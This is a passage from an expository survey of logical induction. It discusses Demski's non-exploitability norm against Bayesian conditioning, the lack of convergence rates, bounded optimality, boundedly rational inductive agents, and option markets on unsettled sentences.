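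The result also covers a growing list of sentences that an efficient program can generate. For example, if we start with a logical inductor for a theory with no special axioms and condition on one more Peano axiom each day, we get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. The universal semimeasure has no such guarantee, as the comparison with Solomonoff's mixture showed.

The theorem allows conditioning but does not require it. When the deductive process publishes ψ, LIA's next prices need not equal the previous day's prices conditioned on ψ, because many markets satisfy the criterion for the enlarged theory.

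### Demski's case for a different norm

Abram Demski argued in 2020 that philosophers should stop treating conditioning as the norm for changing beliefs and instead require that beliefs resist exploitation. He accepts that Lewis's argument applies to people who know how they will update. But a reasoner with limited time generally cannot predict what a calculation will show before finishing it, so she has no complete plan for updating that a bookie could exploit.

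He adds that conditioning does not guarantee some things we want from a reasoner. Suppose a person thinks a coin lands heads either a third or two thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-thirds hypothesis, and each tail halves them. With probability 1, the numbers of heads and tails are equal infinitely often, and each time her probabilities return to 50%. The next toss then moves the two-thirds hypothesis to 67% or 33%, so her probabilities never converge.

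Doob's theorem doesn't protect her, because it covers only the coins she considers possible. A trader could profit from every swing. A trader could also profit if she is poorly calibrated. If sentences she prices at 80 cents are true 90% of the time, a buyer gains 10 cents a share on average, but conditioning does not require her to raise her prices.

A defender of conditioning can answer that the hypotheses were badly chosen. Laplace's rule of succession allows for every bias and would settle near 50%. After h heads in n tosses, it forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Demski replies with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. After 155 tosses Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 83%, and after the next 625, all tails, it gives 17%. The defender could add a hypothesis for this pattern too. Demski admits he does not know who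 would win such an exchange, and that some priors may guarantee convergence.

Demski relaxes the Bayesian rules but also makes the test stricter. This answers critics who have asked how a theory that only relaxes those rules could guarantee more than they do. A classical bookie must be certain of a profit, while the traders who enforce convergence and calibration may risk money and lose some bets. The person with two hypotheses about the coin passes the classical test but fails the stricter one.

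### Conditioning in a larger space

Many Bayesians would say that Jeffrey's man did condition, on a sentence missing from the table. Let E be "the cloth gives exactly this impression by candlelight". Suppose that a green cloth would do so with probability 56%, a blue one with probability 20% and a violet one with probability 3%. Then

P(E) = 0.3 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.24

and conditioning on E gives green 0.168/0.24 = 70%, blue 25% and violet 5%, exactly Jeffrey's figures. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 how general this is. One can represent a shift from P to P<sub>new</sub> as conditioning in a larger space whenever there is a fixed number that P<sub>new</sub>(A)/P(A) never exceeds. For the cloth that number is 7/3.

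This shows that conditioning can describe almost any change after the fact, but not that conditioning produced the change. The man did not have the probabilities 56%, 20% and 3% before he looked. We found them by working backwards from his new opinions. Demski makes the same point about logical induction. One could treat a day's new prices as evidence and condition on them, but the algorithm must find the fixed point before anyone knows what that evidence is.

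The reply works better when the Bayesian can model the source of the evidence in advance. If a neighbour phones to say she thinks she heard the burglar alarm, the owner can condition on the call, using an estimate of how often the neighbour is mistaken. A calculation is harder to treat this way. In a coherent prior, the correct output of a program already has probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing. The larger space of possibilities would have to include cases in which the program returns something else, and the Bayesian would need sensible probabilities for those cases, which is the original problem of logical uncertainty.

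A more serious objection to Demski's norm is that it never rules out a particular change in belief. Beliefs on any finite number of days don't affect whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion, so it could raise its probability for a claim about a remote digit of pi from 10% to 99% on a whim and still satisfy it. Demski accepts that no single update is irrational by his standard. He would not trust every change, and he distinguishes changes that result from further thought from those caused by a mind-altering pill, but he concedes that this distinction is his interpretation and does not follow from the axioms. The theorem of no expected net update does not rule out a change made on a whim either, because it too concerns only the limit.

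Conditioning sets a standard for each change in belief, but that standard comes only from the probabilities the person already had. If she began with a high probability that the digit is a 7 given that the clock strikes three, conditioning allows her to make the same jump when it strikes.

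## Non-exploitability in the limit as a standard of rationality, 2017 to 2026

A reasoner can set any prices on a finite number of days and still meet the criterion. If one market is a logical inductor, so is every market that differs from it on only finitely many days, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations. The same proof covers one altered day or a trillion, because a trader's program can store any finite list of prices.

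A finite record of prices cannot show whether a reasoner meets the criterion. Suppose two reasoners set the same prices, whatever they are, for the first trillion days. If one then switches to LIA's prices and the other charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" from then on, only the first is a logical inductor.

Under the criterion, a market can't repeat the same pricing error forever. It may price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents on any particular day, but not on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, because a trader could buy a share each time.

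Other long-run standards also don't constrain early behavior. For example, whether a forecaster is calibrated in the limit doesn't depend on its first trillion forecasts. Such standards are useful in practice when we know roughly how long we have to wait for good behavior, but in general we can't know this for logical inductors.

### No timetable for the limit

No program can compute, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price stays within a chosen margin of $1, because we could use such a program to determine whether any given sentence is a theorem.

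One of Mercier and colleagues' theorems leads to a similar conclusion by a different argument, though they do not discuss logical induction. Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic to any precision, giving probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. We could go through all the sentences in order. If the first sentence is φ, at least one of φ and not-φ has positive probability, and we would eventually find one that does by running the program. We accept that one, then choose between the second sentence and its negation so that everything accepted so far has positive joint probability, and continue in the same way.

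The accepted sentences never contradict the axioms, because a contradictory combination would have probability zero. The program would therefore decide every sentence of arithmetic consistently with the Peano axioms. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out, so no program can compute such probabilities.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic are probabilities of this kind. No program can calculate, for every sentence, how close each day's price is to its limit, because such a program could be used to compute the limits.

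Mercier and colleagues show that a program can still approach such probabilities, but with no measure of how close it is. One method goes through the list of sentences and accepts each one unless the theory and the earlier choices disprove it. A program can approximate this by searching for disproofs a little longer each day and revising its choices. Mercier and colleagues call the result "wholly unsatisfying". They still defend long-run methods against John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, noting that statisticians routinely rely on large-sample results. But those results come with rates of convergence, which these probabilities lack.

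The complaint applies fully to a logical inductor's limiting prices, but the criterion also constrains how the daily prices of different sentences relate to each other. Suppose seven new sentences appear each day and exactly three of them are true. The sum of the seven prices on the day the sentences appear approaches $3 as the days go on, even if proofs of the individual sentences take centuries. A method that only has to approach the right limit for each sentence could price all seven at $1 until the proofs arrived.

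This also explains how logical induction avoids the impossibility theorem. A program can compute each day's prices, which may be incoherent, but not their limits, which are coherent. Mercier and colleagues end by suggesting probabilities over "impossible worlds", where a reasoner who has learned A and "if A then B" must accept B but need not know every theorem. Plausible worlds already work this way, because B is true in all of them once the database contains both sentences.

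### What LIA guarantees by a given day

The criterion sets no limit on a trader's gains by any particular day, but LIA does, which partly answers the complaint that the theory doesn't cover finite time. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" enters the database on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day afterwards. The trader never loses money, so a budget of $1 leaves its orders unchanged. If it is first on LIA's list, its total gain stays below 3 × 2<sup>2</sup> = $12, so the price is 50 cents or less on fewer than 24 days after the proof appears.

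If the same trader is in position 100, the limit is about 7.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> dollars, which allows the price to stay at 50 cents for about 10<sup>31</sup> days. Both lists produce logical inductors, so the criterion does not help in choosing between them. Anyone who wants sensible prices soon has to put useful traders near the top, much as a Bayesian has to choose a sensible prior.

Even a good position limits only the number of bad days, not when they occur. All 23 might come in the first month, or the last might come a million years later.

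### Endless patience and the limit on traders

The logical induction criterion lets traders trade forever and never requires them to get their money back. One of the earlier traders makes its sixth purchase on a day whose number has 19,729 digits, and it still exploits the market. A reasoner can therefore fail the criterion because of losses too far in the future for anyone to collect, or pass it despite losing money every day for a trillion years.

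The first half of this objection is minor. Patient traders make the test stricter, but LIA passes anyway, so we don't need to excuse a reasoner from it. The second half is more serious. We could count later gains for less, say by multiplying a dollar gained on day n by 0.99<sup>n</sup>, but then a trader who buys one share a day could never gain more than $99, however bad the prices. The test for such traders would have to be whether they gained more than some fixed sum, not whether their gains were unlimited.

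Critics can also object that the limit on computing time is arbitrary. A reasoner must eventually learn a pattern that takes n<sup>1000</sup> steps to detect on day n, but may miss one that takes n<sup>log n</sup> steps, with logarithms to base 10, because this count eventually exceeds every polynomial. Yet the second pattern takes fewer steps to detect on every day from day 2 until day 10<sup>1000</sup>.

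The best reply is to treat the criterion as a family of standards, one for each class of traders, and to state which class is meant. Polynomial time is then a convenient choice, and no single member of the family defines rationality. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also gives no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve, and no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs.

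### Judging a reasoner at a deadline

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1955 passage in which the economist Herbert Simon sought a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacities that organisms really have. His best-known proposal was satisficing, in which a person sets an aspiration level, considers possible solutions, and stops at the first one that reaches it.

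LIA's MarketMaker satisfices in this sense because it stops at the first list of prices that passes its test. But the logical induction criterion does not set a level that a reasoner must reach on any given day.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), give a standard that does apply at a deadline. They complain that much theory in artificial intelligence aims at programs that eventually give the right answer, such as a chess program that finds the best move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The same complaint applies to LIA. Their alternative is bounded optimality. A program l is bounded-optimal for a machine M in a set of environments E if its expected value, V(l, M, E), is at least as high as that of any other program M can run.

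They illustrate this with a mail-sorting machine that has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures, with the numbers from their worked example:

| Procedure | Running time | Value of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs B alone. If it is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, running C alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running A and then B is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, because A's answer is available if the letter arrives early. A procedure that took more than 10 seconds would be worthless even if its answer were perfect, because the next letter would always arrive first.

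Bounded optimality identifies the best programs for a given machine, set of environments with probabilities, and measure of value, but finding those programs may be extremely hard. It also gives odd results for mathematical claims. If the only task is to price "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", the best program prints $1 or zero, whichever is correct, without calculating anything. Bounded optimality would rate that program above every program that reasons, even if whoever wrote it had made a lucky guess. A large set of questions reduces the problem, since a small program can't store all the answers. The logical induction criterion deals with luck by requiring success over an endless series of days, so it cannot judge a single day's prices.

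### From prices to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the limit standard from beliefs to decisions. The agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round it picks one option from a finite list, estimates the reward it will receive, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given.

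They leave this out because of cases like the following. Suppose an agent can take 50 cents for certain or open a box. The box pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents on this occasion, and nothing if it chooses the box. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other.

Hypotheses replace traders. In each round t, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent rejects the hypothesis if the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate, e<sub>t</sub>. The reward the agent receives is r<sub>t</sub>. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions.

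1. It does not overestimate in the long run. For every ε > 0, the average of e<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t</sub> eventually stays below ε.
2. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it has evidence against that hypothesis. It tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests falls towards minus infinity along the rounds in which it rejects the hypothesis.

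For example, suppose the agent chooses in round t between a sure payment of x<sub>t</sub> and a bet that pays $1 if the binary digit of pi at position 2<sup>t</sup> is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x<sub>t</sub>. Because this promise is always met, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x<sub>t</sub>.

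Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the agent can't predict these digits, its tests of this hypothesis pay 50 cents on average, so it must eventually accept the hypothesis too. The same is true of any promise below 50 cents. In the limit, the agent's estimates are therefore at least the larger of 50 cents and x<sub>t</sub>, and the first condition requires it to earn that much on average. To do so, it must bet when x<sub>t</sub> is below 50 cents and take the payment when x<sub>t</sub> is above 50 cents, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

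More generally, if a fast program can identify an option in each round that pays at least L<sub>t</sub> when the agent takes it, and can compute L<sub>t</sub>, then in the limit a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of L<sub>t</sub>. The agent offered the box therefore learns to take the 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that BRIAs exist for any class of hypotheses that a program can list. If each hypothesis takes a number of steps of order g(t), the agent can need only slightly more time, about g(t)q(t) steps, where q may grow as slowly as we like. Apart from trivial cases, a number of steps of order g(t) isn't enough if the class contains every hypothesis computable in that time. We can choose the class freely, for example all computable hypotheses or all programs of 8 megabytes.

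The algorithm auctions each decision. Hypotheses can't bid more than they own, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again after losing its money. In the paper's example, the hypothesis in position i receives 1/(t × i²) in round t.

Because these rewards arrive immediately, we can compute bounds on some waiting times, which we can't do in general for a logical inductor. A hypothesis that always keeps its promises never loses money, so the agent must match those promises once the hypothesis's allowances add up to $1. This takes 4,550 rounds for the third hypothesis on the list and about 1.5 × 10<sup>43</sup> for the tenth, so the bounds may be useless in practice.

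Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave sensibly only in the limit. They say that no theory could tell us at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing time on any problem. They give no proof, and the claim seems too strong if it is about what a theory can define. Bounded optimality defines the best use of ten hours for a given machine and set of problems, although it may give no workable way to find it.

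They also considered a simpler approach, in which an agent chooses the option with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor. This fails because it relies on claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and no outcomes can correct those claims. BRIAs avoid such claims, but their definition does not ensure that their estimates respect the logical relations between sentences. Whether one could add coherence to the definition is an open question.

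### Options on sentences that nothing settles

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* assumes that every choice yields its reward immediately. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* instead considers bets that no observation or proof may ever settle. It objects that logical induction relies on a formal theory chosen in advance and gives no reason to trust that theory, and that it doesn't account for how "there is an x such that P(x)" relates to P(0), P(1) and so on. The second objection is overstated. The theory proves that P(5) implies the existential claim, so in the limit the price of that claim must be at least the price of P(5). However, a logical inductor doesn't satisfy Gaifman's stronger requirement about universal claims.

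The proposal replaces ordinary shares with options in a game:

- A share of "there is an x such that P(x)" lets its holder choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for one that says P is true of some number on the list.
- With a share of "for every x, P(x)", the other side chooses the list, and the holder receives a share that says P is true of every number on it.

The exchanges continue until the remaining sentence is simple enough to check. For the twin prime conjecture, the other side might name 1,000, and the holder could answer with the twin primes 1,019 and 1,021. Traders in effect pay for the right to play, and the market needs no axioms.

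As in logical induction, prices converge, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The paper's main theorem states that a sentence's price approaches $1 if some computable strategy for its game beats every computable opponent. If the twin prime conjecture is true, searching for the next pair is such a strategy, so the price should approach $1 even if no theory in use can prove the conjecture.

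The proof has a gap. In it, a trader buys cheap shares and wins the games, but the rules let a player pass while it calculates, so a player can avoid losing by passing forever. Someone with a share of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would wait for the other side to name an even number and might never be paid.

Forcing players to move would not fix the theorem. The sentence G says that its own price falls below every positive amount infinitely often. If G is false, an opponent can win by naming an amount that the price eventually stays above, so the theorem implies that the price approaches zero, which would make G true. If G is true, the holder can win by searching for days with a low price, so the theorem implies that the price approaches $1, which would make G false. A program can compute this market's prices, so the theorem cannot cover every sentence of this form.

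The argument does work for sentences such as "this program eventually stops", where the holder makes the only move and gets paid for a correct answer. But Peano arithmetic proves every true sentence of that kind, so a logical inductor's probabilities for them also converge to 1. For sentences that no proof will settle, the options give traders something definite to buy, but the paper doesn't establish what their prices will be.

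### Laws that come from the choice of bets

A logical inductor's limiting prices obey the laws of probability partly because the definition of a plausible world includes classical logic. In every such world, exactly one of φ and not-φ pays, so a trader who buys both for 40 cents each is certain to gain. Suppose we also allowed worlds in which neither share pays, as we might if "true" meant "provable". The trader could then lose 80 cents, and a market could keep those prices without any trader exploiting it in this way.

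If traders can bet on every combination of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", and those bets pay out by the classical rules, then avoiding exploitation requires the prices of φ and not-φ to add up to $1 in the limit. Because this theorem assumes classical payouts, it is not an independent argument for classical logic.

One could instead start with a market in arbitrary goods priced between zero and $1, and see what logic follows from its safe trades, meaning those that can never lose money. A certificate that pays if it rains is always worth at least as much as one that pays if it rains and is windy, so exchanging the second for the first is safe. Such exchanges correspond to implications. Someone who sells a good short and sets aside $1 to cover the debt holds a position worth $1 minus the good's price, which matches negation in a logic that allows degrees of truth. But a good worth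 50 cents and its negation would then both be half true, and "one or the other" need not be worth $1. Deriving classical probability from such a market would require a further assumption about which contracts traders can buy and how those contracts pay out.

### A single meeting between two programs

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians dated 13 September, introduces logical induction through game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program can search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other.

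A program of this kind can't express partial confidence, since it either finds a proof within its time limit or doesn't. Levine presents logical induction as one way to address this. A program could assign a probability to "the other program will cooperate" and revise it as more theorems become available. The survey calls this a mathematically precise way for a reasoner with limited computing power to update its confidence before a proof appears.

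The description is accurate for an endless series of such questions, but for a single meeting with one unfamiliar program, the criterion allows any price on the day of the decision. The theory of BRIAs also allows very different outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can settle into cooperating almost always or defecting almost always.
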